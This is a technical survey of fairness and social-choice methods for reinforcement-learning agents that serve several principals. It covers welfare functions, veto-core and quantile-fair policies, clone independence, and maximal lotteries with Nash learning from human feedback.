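$$W\big(\mathbb{E}[v]\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[W(v)\big]$$

One measure applies the fairness formula to expected returns, and another averages the formula's value over the returns that people actually receive. For the Nash, Gini and maximin functions, the second measure is never larger than the first. The difference comes from outcomes that are unequal in practice but balanced on average.

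Fan and colleagues choose the expected welfare of realised returns over the welfare of expected returns. They compare a coin toss between returns of (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a policy that always gives both principals slightly less than 0.5. The welfare of expected returns is higher for the toss, although every run leaves one principal with nothing. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) hold instead that only the welfare of expected returns can guarantee fair treatment. But the theorem behind their method concerns the expected welfare of realised returns, so the method can optimise something other than their stated goal.

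Each choice has a drawback that Harsanyi's theorem predicts. In Fan and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob both expect slightly more from the toss, so an agent that rejects it goes against both of them. The loss is small there, but it can be large. In the previous section's example of two equally likely jobs, favouring Alice in one and Bob in the other gave each an expected 5, against 3.9 for the compromise plan. But one of them gets nothing whichever job comes up, so the product of their realised returns is always 0 and the agent picks the compromise. Applying the formula to expected returns avoids this mistake but violates the independence axiom, because it rates a toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) above both outcomes.

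The choice matters less for a task with many small steps, because a coin toss at each of a thousand steps gives Alice and Bob nearly equal totals in almost every run. The choice matters a great deal when the agent allocates something only once, such as a donor heart.

Tu and colleagues prove that fairness formulas are less necessary when the principals are interchangeable, with the same states, actions, rewards and starting probabilities, and the agent treats them symmetrically. In that case, a policy that maximises their average return is also optimal under every welfare function that is concave, never falls when someone's return rises, does not depend on who receives which return, and equals $c$ when everyone receives $c$. This is because randomly shuffling the principals' roles under any policy gives each of them the average return in expectation, which cannot lower welfare under any such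 function.

The result holds only for expected returns. Tossing a coin at each step treats Alice and Bob symmetrically and maximises their average, but in half of all runs one of them gets nothing. The theorem also does not apply when principals want different things, as real principals usually do.

### Remembering who has been served

Multiplying the rewards at each step would give every policy in the two-step example a score of 0. Even an agent that multiplies only at the end cannot choose well from the current state alone, because the right action at the second step is to serve whoever missed out at the first.

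Suppose the agent planned to serve Alice first and Bob second. After serving Alice, it considers only the returns still to come. The product of those returns is 0 × 1 = 0 if it gives Bob the unit, whereas tossing a coin for the unit gives each person an expected return of one half, for a product of 0.25. The agent therefore abandons its plan and tosses the coin. Siddique and colleagues (2020) show that the generalised Gini function can cause the same problem, which decision theorists call dynamic inconsistency. They also prove that the agent can avoid it by maximising the long-run average reward instead of the discounted return, provided that it can always get back to the states that matter in the long run.

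Memory becomes more valuable as the number of principals grows. In an example from Fan and colleagues, chance first gives one unit to one of $n$ principals. The agent must then give one unit to every principal but one. If it leaves out the one who already has a unit, everyone ends with 1 and the Nash welfare is 1. Otherwise, someone ends with nothing and the Nash welfare is 0. An agent with no memory chooses correctly with probability $1/n$, so with ten principals its expected Nash welfare is 0.1, compared with 1 for an agent that remembers who received the first unit.

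Siddique and colleagues (2026) add the running totals to the state. If $T$ is the list of totals so far and $r$ the list of rewards for the next step, the agent receives a single reward equal to the improvement in welfare:

$$\tilde{r} = W(T + r) - W(T)$$

After Alice has received the first unit, serving Bob raises the product from 0 to 1 and earns a reward of 1, while serving Alice again earns nothing. Over all the steps, these rewards add up to the final welfare minus the starting welfare. The problem is again an ordinary MDP with one reward, but it can have a huge number of states. After an agent has given out 100 units, there are 101 possible pairs of totals for two principals and about 4.3 trillion possible lists of totals for ten.

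Better algorithms cannot remove this difficulty entirely. Fan and colleagues consider an agent that receives items one at a time and gives each to one of its principals. Finding the policy with the highest Nash welfare then amounts to finding the best division of indivisible goods. Earlier work proved that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to that division unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

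Expected returns are much easier to work with because they depend linearly on the occupancy measure, so maximising a concave welfare function of them is a convex problem. Siddique and colleagues (2020) prove that the agent then needs no memory, although it may have to randomise. For example, the policy that tosses a coin at each step needs no record of who has been served and still achieves the maximum product of 1.

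### Experiments

Fan and colleagues tested an algorithm that keeps running totals and chooses the action with the highest welfare, based on both the totals so far and predicted future returns. In their first environment, a taxi serves several routes, each with its own reward and an unlimited supply of passengers, but can carry only one passenger at a time. Fan and colleagues compared their algorithm with the best weighted sum they could find by searching over weights, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

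No set of weights made the taxi serve every route. The weighted sum had the highest total reward and the lowest Nash welfare, while the new algorithm had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total. But simply rotating between policies that each specialise in one route came close to the new algorithm, once Fan and colleagues had found the best switching interval, 227 steps. Much of the weighted sum's failure in this test therefore came from sticking to one policy.

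In Fan and colleagues' second environment, agents collected gold, gems and swords. The weighted-sum agent neglected swords. When the researchers raised the reward for a sword to 50, it collected swords and ignored gems. The Nash agent kept roughly the same balance in both cases.

Siddique and colleagues (2026) asked whether one can make an agent fairer after training. They took agents that had learned to maximise total reward and left them unchanged. A separate network, trained on records of the agents' behaviour, estimated how much each action would improve the Gini welfare given the totals so far. At run time the agent became more likely to take the actions that this network rated highly. One test was a 10 × 10 grid with four crops, each counting as a separate objective. With PPO, a standard learning algorithm, the average results over five training runs were:

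| Agent | Total reward | Least-harvested crop | Most-harvested crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the total | 700.3 | 0.01 | 700.2 |
| The same agent, adjusted at run time | 804.1 | 0.03 | 723.5 |
| Trained on Gini welfare | 483.1 | 52.1 | 203.5 |

Siddique and colleagues conclude that the adjusted agents are both fair and efficient. The table supports efficiency much better than fairness, because the least-harvested crop still gets almost nothing. The adjustment raised the total by about 15%, so the original agent was evidently not maximising it. Training on Gini welfare from the start helped the worst-off crop here but failed with two other learning algorithms, which left it at 0.00 and 0.05, so a fair objective does not guarantee a fair agent. The run-time method did better in a test with two endangered species, sea otters and the abalones they eat, where the adjusted agents produced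 the most even populations and did best for the scarcer species.

Kubo and colleagues trained one network that takes the desired trade-off as an input, so that a user can change it without retraining. They first tested 100 trade-offs in a four-state MDP. Weighted sums reached only the corners of the Pareto front, while their method also covered the points in between. They then ranked six methods on eight larger tasks, with eight training runs each. On hypervolume, which measures how large a region of possible returns the discovered policies match or beat, their method had an average rank of 1.75 and weighted sums 4.25. On average utility for users with different preferences, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, with overlapping margins of error, so the benefit to users of covering more of the front was much less certain. In all three sets of experiments, the objectives were routes, resources, crops,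 species or aspects of a task, and no human principals took part.

### Is one reward enough?

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. Vamplew and co-authors replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), where "scalar" means a single number. In a later overview, Vamplew and colleagues repeat the claim that separate objectives may lead to aligned behaviour that is "difficult or impossible" to achieve with a scalar reward.

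Whether a single reward can represent a welfare function depends on whether the function applies to realised or expected returns. For realised returns, the reward $\tilde{r}$ above is a single number, and an agent that maximises it also maximises expected welfare. Silver and his co-authors' position holds in that case, although calculating $\tilde{r}$ requires keeping a separate total for each principal. For expected returns, Vamplew and colleagues are right, because no single reward can rank a coin toss between two policies above both of them, as the Nash welfare function sometimes does. This brings the dispute back to whether a group's choices should obey the independence axiom.

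In practice, "difficult" may matter more than "impossible". Once the rewards are added together, the total does not show who received what, and a designer who later wants a different trade-off usually has to retrain the agent. Keeping objectives separate avoids both problems, but most existing methods, according to Vamplew and colleagues, are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and most research considers between two and four. An agent with a separate objective for every principal could easily need hundreds.

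## Voting over whole policies

Maximin and the generalised Gini function compare Alice's return directly with Bob's, and the Nash welfare function depends on where each scale has its zero. To avoid both the comparison and the dependence on zero, Alamdari and colleagues replace each return with a rank, which is the share of all possible policies that the principal likes no better than the one in question. The agent then applies voting rules to the ranks.

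### Ranking by volume

A rank normally counts candidates, but an agent that can randomise has infinitely many policies. Alamdari and colleagues therefore measure volume. Each policy corresponds to a point in the occupancy polytope $\mathcal{O}$, and a set of policies counts as large if it fills much of the polytope. They include the factor $1-\gamma$ in the return, which makes $J_i(\pi)$ the dot product of occupancy and reward. The share of policies that give principal $i$ a return of at most $v$ is

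$$F_i(v) = \frac{\text{vol}\{d \in \mathcal{O} : d \cdot R_i \le v\}}{\text{vol}(\mathcal{O})}$$

and the rank of policy $\pi$ for that principal is $F_i(J_i(\pi))$. Her worst policy has rank 0 and her best has rank 1. A rank of 0.7 means that a policy drawn at random from the polytope has a 70% chance of being no better for her.

The three plans from earlier give Alice and Bob returns of 10 and 0 (A), 0 and 1 (B), and 7 and 0.8 (C). If there is a single state, in which the agent repeatedly chooses A, B or C, an occupancy measure records only how often it takes each action, so the polytope is a triangle with A, B and C at its corners. Policies that Alice likes equally lie on a straight line. The line through C meets the opposite side at a mixture of 70% A and 30% B, which also gives her 7. The policies she likes less than C lie on B's side of this line and make up 70% of the triangle's area,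 so C's rank for Alice is 0.7. The same reasoning gives 0.8 for Bob.

Doubling Bob's rewards, or applying any other positive affine transformation to them, changes neither his line nor the ranks. Alamdari and colleagues want this property partly because no one can tell apart, from a person's behaviour, reward functions that differ only by such a transformation.

The agent can work with volumes instead of listing the policies. A randomised algorithm published by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan in 1991 can approximate these volumes efficiently. The agent must know the MDP and every principal's reward function, and the principals must share a discount factor, because otherwise they have no common polytope.

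### The proportional veto core

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed the proportional veto core in 1981 for elections with a finite list of candidates. Under it, any x% of voters can together veto x% of the candidates. According to *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026), it gives minorities substantial protection, and researchers have since applied it to siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel.

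For policies, a group $S$ of the $n$ principals blocks $\pi$ if there is a set of policies $\mathcal{O}'$ that every member prefers to $\pi$ and that is large enough:

$$\frac{\text{vol}(\mathcal{O}')}{\text{vol}(\mathcal{O})} \ge 1 - \frac{|S|}{n} + \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The core consists of the policies that no group blocks. Suppose there are two actions, $a$ and $b$, and four principals, three of whom like only $a$ while the fourth likes only $b$. If a policy takes $a$ less than 75% of the time, more than a quarter of all policies are better for the first three principals, so they block it. If it takes $a$ more than 75% of the time, the fourth principal blocks it. Ignoring the tolerance, the core contains only the policy that takes $a$ 75% of the time and $b$ 25% of the time.

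To find a policy in the core, Alamdari and colleagues use an algorithm that Chaudhury and co-authors developed for federated learning, in which many participants train one model without pooling their data. Each principal in turn removes the part of the remaining polytope that she likes least, which is slightly less than $1/n$ of the original volume. The agent finds each cut by binary search. Some policies always remain after the last turn, and the agent picks the one with the highest total return.

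No group $S$ can block the result. Each member likes the final policy at least as much as any policy she struck out, and together the members of $S$ struck out about $|S|/n$ of the polytope. The remainder is too small to contain the set of commonly preferred policies that $S$ would need to block the result. The core is therefore never empty, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time if it can call a routine that estimates volumes.

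The order of turns matters, however. In the example with three plans, if Alice goes first, she removes half the triangle. Bob then removes nearly all of the other half, leaving only a sliver around his favourite among the policies she left. Alice gets about 5.9 and Bob 0.83. If Bob goes first, Alice gets about 7.6 and Bob 0.63. Both results are in the core, but the last to move has a clear advantage. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) lists a rule for ordinary elections, SimultaneousVeto, that also elects from the core. Letting the principals remove policies at the same time should eliminate the advantage here too.

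The core protects large groups much better than individuals. It guarantees one principal among ten only a policy they prefer to roughly the worst tenth of the polytope, and it guarantees one among a thousand almost nothing.

### Quantile fairness

Quantile fairness promises everyone the same minimum rank, however many principals there are. A policy is $q$-quantile fair if

$$F_i(J_i(\pi)) \ge q \quad \text{for every principal } i$$

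By the formula, a larger $q$ is more demanding, since $q = 0.9$ means that each principal likes the policy at least as well as 90% of the alternatives. Alamdari and colleagues also describe such a policy as being in each principal's "top $q$-fraction", which reads as if a smaller $q$ were more demanding.

The idea comes from work by Babichenko and co-authors on dividing indivisible goods. They show that, if a conjecture is true, there is always some division that each person likes at least as well as $1/(2e)$, or about 18%, of all possible divisions. For policies, Alamdari and colleagues prove a guarantee twice as large, $1/e$ or about 37%, without relying on a conjecture.

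Their proof uses the polytope's centroid, or centre of mass. The mathematician Branko Grünbaum showed in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a $d$-dimensional convex body leaves each side with at least this share of the volume:

$$\left(\frac{d}{d+1}\right)^d$$

A triangle shows where the number comes from. Its centroid lies a third of the way up from the base. A cut through it parallel to the base leaves a smaller triangle on top with sides 2/3 as long, so its area is (2/3)² = 4/9 of the whole. The corresponding share is 1/2 in one dimension and 27/64 in three, and it falls towards $1/e$ as the number of dimensions grows.

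Suppose the agent follows the policy at the centroid. The policies that principal $i$ likes no better than this one lie on one side of a hyperplane through the centroid. By Grünbaum's inequality, they make up at least $(d/(d+1))^d$ of the polytope's volume, which is more than $1/e$. The argument applies to each principal separately, so the bound doesn't depend on how many there are.

No higher guarantee is possible for a given number of dimensions. Suppose there are three actions and three principals, each of whom dislikes a different action and is equally content with the other two. If the agent takes action $i$ with frequency $x_i$, the policies that principal $i$ likes no better are those that take action $i$ at least as often. They form a triangle with sides $1-x_i$ times as long as those of the triangle of all policies, so principal $i$ gives the policy a rank of $(1-x_i)^2$. At least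 one action must have a frequency of 1/3 or more, and the principal who dislikes it gives the policy a rank of at most 4/9.

In Alamdari and colleagues' example, in both the preprint and the published version, each principal instead likes one action. The rank is then $1-(1-x_i)^2$, and an equal mixture gives everyone a rank of 5/9, which is above the supposed limit. The error occurs because their proof measures the policies that are better than the chosen one, whereas their definition measures those that are no better. The example works if each principal dislikes one action, so the theorem stands.

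The guarantee itself is weak. The centroid is the average of all occupancy measures, and the agent can compute it without knowing what anybody wants. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this and have the agent look for the highest $q$ that it can achieve, a rule they call max-quantile. For a given $q$, the agent works out the return that each principal needs, $F_i^{-1}(q)$, and checks whether any policy gives everyone at least that much:

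$$d \in \mathcal{O}, \qquad d \cdot R_i \ge F_i^{-1}(q) \quad \text{for every } i$$

This is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. If it has a solution, the agent tries a higher $q$, and if not, a lower one. In the example with three plans, at $q = 0.7$ Alice needs 7 and Bob 0.75, and C meets both requirements. At $q = 0.8$ Alice needs 7.55 and Bob 0.8, but a policy that gives Alice 7.55 leaves Bob with at most 0.65. The search ends at a $q$ of about 0.727, where the agent takes C about 95% of the time and A otherwise.

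Several policies may reach the highest $q$. The agent then picks the one with the highest total return, as in the veto algorithm, so the result is Pareto optimal. If this total uses raw returns, the choice among the tied policies again depends on the principals' units.

### Approval and Borda

Under $\alpha$-approval, a principal approves of every policy whose rank for her is at least $\alpha$, and the agent looks for a policy with the most approvals. At $\alpha = 0.7$, both Alice and Bob approve of C. At $\alpha = 0.8$, no policy gets both approvals. A, B and C get one each, so the result depends on how the agent breaks ties.

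When $\alpha$ is at most $1/e$, a unanimously approved policy always exists, and the agent can find it with the algorithm for quantile fairness. When $\alpha$ is above 7/8, finding the winning policy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. In the proof, each principal cares about the agent's answers to two yes-or-no questions. A policy ranks above 7/8 for a principal only if the agent gives each of her preferred answers with probability above one half. Rounding every probability to a definite yes or no therefore keeps every approval, and an agent that could find the winner could also solve a logic problem known to be NP-hard. These results leave the range between $1/e$ and 7/8 open.

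Plurality is the extreme case, $\alpha = 1$, in which a principal approves only of policies that are optimal for her. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than a share $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the highest possible number of approvals. To prove this, Alamdari and colleagues construct an MDP with one state for each pair of conflicting principals, in which the agent must favour one of the two. A policy can be optimal for every member of a group only if no two members conflict, so finding the plurality winner amounts to finding the largest group without conflicts.

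The Borda count adds up the ranks:

$$\text{Borda}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(J_i(\pi))$$

In the example, C scores 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5, while A and B score 1 each, and no mixture scores higher than C. An and Du (2026) write in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference-based training of language models also implicitly applies the Borda count.

Nobody knows how hard it is to find the Borda winner in general, though Alamdari and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard. It is difficult because $F_i$ curves upwards at low returns and flattens out at high ones. If the winner lies on the flattening part for every principal, standard convex optimisation finds it. Otherwise, Alamdari and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, which can be slow in the worst case but often works well in practice. Some of the variables must be 0 or 1, and the method needs one such variable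 per principal for approval and many more for Borda.

A max-quantile policy is also a passable substitute for the Borda winner. If everyone's rank for the policy is at least $q$, its Borda score is at least $qn$. No policy can score more than $n$, so it reaches at least a fraction $q$ of the highest score, and the best $q$ is always at least $1/e$.

The rules differ sharply in how much weight they give to the number of principals who like each option. For the four principals above, three of whom like $a$ and one $b$, the Borda winner takes $a$ all the time, the veto core gives $a$ 75% of the time, and max-quantile gives it 50%. Max-quantile would still give $b$ half the time if 99 principals liked $a$ and one liked $b$. That may suit an agent that acts for a few organisations with equal standing, but it is hard to defend for an agent that serves a large population.

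All these methods also require the agent to hold the vote only once and keep to the result. Otherwise max-quantile can be dynamically inconsistent, like the fairness formulas in the previous section. For example, if the agent held another vote after serving Alice, it would toss a coin for the unit it had planned to give Bob.

### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector responsible for five warehouses. Each warehouse is in a normal, risky or incident stage, so there are 3⁵ = 243 states. At each step the inspector visits at most one warehouse, which returns it to normal. Any other warehouse that is normal or risky moves one stage closer to an incident with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Each principal cares about certain warehouses and receives a penalty when one of them has an incident that the inspector is not attending to.

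The researchers multiplied each principal's penalties by a random number between 0.25 and the number of principals. In one set-up, five principals each cared about a different warehouse. In the other, ten principals each cared about a random selection of warehouses. The results are averages over ten random instances. Before scoring, the researchers rescaled each principal's return so that her worst policy counts as 0 and her best as 1. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, where 0 is perfect equality. It is not the same as the Gini welfare function. Both measures use the rescaled returns.

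| Rule | Gini index, 5 principals | Nash welfare, 5 principals | Gini index, 10 principals | Nash welfare, 10 principals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Maximin (with leximin tie-breaking) | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
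| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

With five principals, max-quantile and Borda gave each principal a little over half of what she could have had, while the sum almost ignored one of them. With ten principals, max-quantile again had the lowest inequality. Its Nash welfare was slightly below that of Borda and the approval rules, but the standard errors of about 0.02 are too large to separate them. Alamdari and colleagues did not include the veto core. They left plurality out of the table, but report that it served one randomly selected principal perfectly and ignored almost all the others.

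The comparison with the sum is less informative than it looks, because the sum and maximin used raw rewards while the researchers measured the results on rescaled returns. The largest possible multiplier is 20 times the smallest with five principals and 40 times with ten. A principal with a large multiplier counts for more in the sum. Maximin also tends to favour her, because the rewards are penalties and her raw return is therefore often the lowest. The experiment confirms that both rules depend on the units, which was already clear from their formulas.

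Alamdari and colleagues did not test a sum of rescaled returns, such as the rules Peitler and Schlag derive, or maximin on rescaled returns. Either would have been easy to add, since finding a principal's best and worst returns takes two linear programs, while estimating the ranks took 500,000 random policies per instance and up to two hours on 20 parallel processes. A sum of rescaled returns might still have left some principal with a low return. Maximin on rescaled returns would probably have come close to max-quantile, because it directly raises the lowest rescaled return. Without these comparisons, the experiment cannot show that ranking policies works better than rescaling the rewards.

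The ranks in the experiment are also estimates, which the researchers read off a smooth curve fitted to each principal's returns from the random policies. The rules probably choose policies that are better than almost all the random ones, so the ranks of the chosen policies depend on the end of the curve with few samples.

Alamdari and colleagues report that every rule ran in under ten minutes once the ranks were available. They expect to need better algorithms to go beyond thousands of principals, states and actions. Text generation far exceeds that size if each state is the text so far and each action adds the next word or part of a word. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies social choice to policies in such an MDP without measuring volumes. It gives each statement one score per participant, based on how probable the text is for that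 participant, and looks for the statement whose lowest score is highest. For policies that randomise, it uses another form of the core, based on expected probabilities. Neither method needs a polytope, because both treat the probabilities as comparable between people.

### What a high rank is worth

A policy's rank measures how it compares with all other policies, which can differ greatly from how much the principal gets out of it. Suppose there is one state with 100 actions, and Alice likes only the first. The share of policies that take the first action more often than a frequency $x$ is $(1-x)^{99}$. A policy that takes it 2.3% of the time therefore has rank 0.9 for Alice but gives her only 2.3% of her highest possible return. Carol dislikes only the second action. A policy that takes every action equally often gives her 99% of her highest possible return, but its rank for her is only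 0.37.

Under max-quantile, Alice would count as well served and Carol as badly served. Rescaled returns give the opposite result, and they too are unaffected by positive affine transformations. Objecting to arbitrary units is therefore no reason to prefer ranks by volume to rescaled returns. Borda and max-quantile also make a comparison between people, since they count one percentile of the polytope equally for everyone. A defender of these rules would need to explain why a percentile is the right unit.

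The rank is usually explained as a comparison between the chosen policy and a random one. The random policy depends on how the designers describe the agent's options, so a small change to the list of actions can change the comparison.

### Duplicated actions

Suppose that there is one state with two actions. Alice likes only $a$ and Bob likes only $b$. The polytope is a line segment, and max-quantile takes each action half the time. Now the designers split $a$ into two buttons, $a_1$ and $a_2$, that do exactly the same thing. Nothing has changed for Alice or Bob, but the polytope is now a triangle. If the agent takes $b$ with frequency $t$, the ranks are

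$$F_{\text{Alice}} = (1-t)^2, \qquad F_{\text{Bob}} = 1-(1-t)^2$$

Max-quantile makes the two principals' ranks equal, so $(1-t)^2 = 1/2$ and $t$ is about 0.29. The probability of Bob's action drops from 50% to 29% because Alice's action $a$ has a duplicate, and with ten copies of $a$ it drops to under 7%. The veto core gives the same answers, since with two principals it guarantees each a rank of about one half.

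Duplicating a plan does not change the Borda count's result in this case, because the two ranks always add up to 1, but it can in others. Suppose there are three plans again, and two principals have Alice's rewards while one has Bob's. The winning policy always chooses C. After the designers duplicate A, the winning policy chooses A about 39% of the time.

In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman addressed this problem in voting theory by proposing a requirement called independence of clones. As *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) explains it, adding duplicates of a candidate should not change who wins, except that one duplicate may replace another. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a group choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant. Listing the Chinese restaurant twice should not change where they eat.

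Under plurality, duplicates hurt the candidate they copy. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), 62 of 100 voters prefer $a$ to $b$. When a duplicate of $a$ enters, these voters split 28 to 34 between the two, and $b$ wins with 38. Under the ordinary Borda count, duplicates can help instead. The same paper proves that a candidate that loses a two-way contest by any margin can win once enough slightly inferior copies of it enter, provided at least one voter prefers it to its rival.

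An obvious reply is to merge duplicates before the vote. If two actions in the same state have the same consequences and give every principal the same rewards, a program can detect this and delete one of them. Near-duplicates are harder. Suppose a thermostat has one cool setting and twenty warm ones, a tenth of a degree apart. No two settings are identical, but the number of warm ones favours whoever likes warmth. The designers would have to decide how close two settings must be to count as one, and Bob's share would depend on that decision.

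Another reply is to choose a voting rule that is less affected by duplicates. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) tests four rules on real data that contain near-duplicates, and finds that instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs were much more robust than Borda and plurality. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. Ranked pairs accepts majority victories from the largest to the smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle. It is not obvious how to extend either rule to a polytope, because the first eliminates candidates one at a time and the second sorts every pair.

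The agent could instead calculate volumes in the set of achievable returns, where each point lists the returns that a policy gives the principals, rather than in the occupancy polytope. Duplicating an action adds no new points, so Alice and Bob would each keep 50%. Rescaling someone's rewards multiplies all volumes by the same factor, so the shares don't change. This set is also convex, so Grünbaum's inequality still applies and the guarantee of $1/e$ still holds.

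But Alice's rank for a policy would then depend on what the other principals want. In the example with three plans, a policy that gives her 5 has rank 0.36 when Bob takes part and 0.5 when she is the only principal. Maximin on rescaled returns avoids this problem as well. It gives Alice and Bob half the time each, however many buttons there are, because duplicates do not change anyone's best or worst return.

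## Choosing by pairwise comparison, without any reward

The voting rules in the previous section use each principal's reward function to rank the agent's options by return, and those ranks depend on how the designers describe the options. A method based more fully on preferences uses only each principal's comparisons between two courses of action, without rewards or ranks, to look for a policy that no other policy beats.

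### Comparisons instead of scores

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent on comparisons. A person picks the better of two trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in two attempts at a task. People usually find this easier than giving scores. Drago, Mussi and Metelli describe three ways to use these comparisons in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*. The agent can learn a policy directly from them, fit a utility for whole trajectories, or fit a Markovian reward for single steps. A Markovian reward makes planning easiest but can express the fewest preferences.

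Developers of language models often fit a reward. They typically use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ depends on the difference between the rewards:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to this step for two reasons. A reward ranks all behaviour from best to worst, but a group's majority preferences may not form such a ranking. Small errors in the fitted rewards can also have large effects. If raters are split evenly between two options, a slight error makes the agent choose one of them almost every time.

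In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) add that the reward fitted to a response depends on which other responses the raters compared it with. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first.

### A majority cycle and Arrow's theorem

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol rank three new plans, X, Y and Z:

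| Principal | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Carol | Z | X | Y |

Alice and Carol prefer X to Y, Alice and Bob prefer Y to Z, and Bob and Carol prefer Z to X. Each plan therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although each principal's own ranking is coherent. No reward can match these majorities, because it would have to satisfy r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X). If three people ranked three plans at random, a cycle like this would occur one time in 18, and cycles become more common with more plans.

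In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem is not specific to majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one complete and transitive group ranking. With three or more options and a finite number of people, no such rule meets all three of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
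- No dictator: there is no one whose strict preferences always become the group's.

If the options are policies, the theorem rules out a group ranking that meets all three conditions. Majority voting meets them, but its result may not be transitive. The Borda count always gives a transitive ranking but violates independence, so duplicating a plan could change the winner.

Adding rewards avoids the theorem by using more information than rankings contain. Suppose first, second and third choices are worth 10, 5 and 0 to Alice and Bob, and 100, 50 and 0 to Carol. The totals are 60 for X, 15 for Y and 105 for Z. There is no cycle, but the group's ranking is the same as Carol's because her numbers are larger.

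### A lottery that no plan beats

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, and an agent only has to choose. It can also choose at random. Let $M(x,y)$ be the share of principals who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the share who prefer $y$ to $x$. In the cycle, M(X,Y), M(Y,Z) and M(Z,X) are all 1/3. A maximal lottery is a random choice $p$ such that, for every other lottery $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p,\; y \sim q}\left[M(x,y)\right] \ge 0$$

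Choosing each plan with probability 1/3 meets this condition. Against X, the lottery ties when it draws X, loses by 1/3 when it draws Y, and wins by 1/3 when it draws Z. Each draw is equally likely, so the average margin is 0, and the same holds against Y, Z and any mixture of the three. A coin toss between X and Y is not maximal, because against X it ties half the time and loses by 1/3 the other half.

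The same lottery is the solution to a game much like rock, paper, scissors. Two players each secretly name a plan, and a randomly chosen principal takes a point from the player whose plan she likes less and gives it to the other, so the game is zero-sum. A player who always names X will lose on average to one who names Z. If both name each plan a third of the time, neither can do better by changing, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

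John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a game of this kind has an equilibrium for any finite number of plans. Because the two players are in the same position, an equilibrium strategy scores at least 0 on average against every opposing strategy. This is the definition of a maximal lottery, so one always exists. If one plan beats every other by a majority, the lottery chooses it with certainty.

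Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, credit Germain Kreweras with the idea of maximal lotteries and Peter Fishburn with developing it. They note that exact duplicates of a plan do not affect a maximal lottery, which is an advantage over the volume-based rules in the previous section. Near-duplicates still can, because if two plans tie, a slightly improved copy of one that beats both by a single vote takes all the probability.

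Munos and colleagues use a cycle to argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided population better than a reward does. Suppose there are three responses and three groups of people, each with only one strict preference:

| Group | Preference | Share of population | Share after a small shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Response 2 over response 1 | 32% | 34% |
| 2 | Response 1 over response 3 | 34% | 33% |
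| 3 | Response 3 over response 2 | 34% | 33% |

An agent that maximises a fitted reward always gives response 1 under the first set of shares and always gives response 2 after the shift. The equilibrium gives the three responses with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32% before the shift, and 33%, 33% and 34% after it.

This argument depends on the cycle. With only two options, the maximal lottery picks the one that 51% of people prefer, and the other 49% get nothing. It does not solve Swamy and colleagues' problem of two equally popular options, because a slight error in the preference model would still make the lottery put all the probability on one of them.

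The method also helps little when two principals disagree. In the earlier example, Alice ranked the plans A, C, B and Bob ranked them B, C, A. Every comparison between two plans is a tie, so every lottery over them is maximal, including a coin toss between A and B.

### Algorithms that play the game

A computer can find a maximal lottery over a short list of plans by linear programming. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so Munos and colleagues have it play the game during training, a method they call Nash learning from human feedback. For each prompt, the current policy generates one response and an opponent policy generates another. The preference model estimates the probability that a person prefers the first, and the training algorithm uses this probability as the current policy's reward. A penalty keeps the policy close to the original model.

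The choice of opponent matters because training can cycle, as a player of rock, paper, scissors might switch from rock to paper to scissors and back. In many algorithms for such games, only the average of all the policies so far approaches the equilibrium, and storing every past version of a large language model takes a lot of storage space. Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, uses a blend of the current policy and the original model as the opponent. They prove that the final policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, provided the policy can set the probability of each response separately. A large neural network can't do this exactly. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the final policy converges in a more realistic setting, and adds a step to stabilise training.

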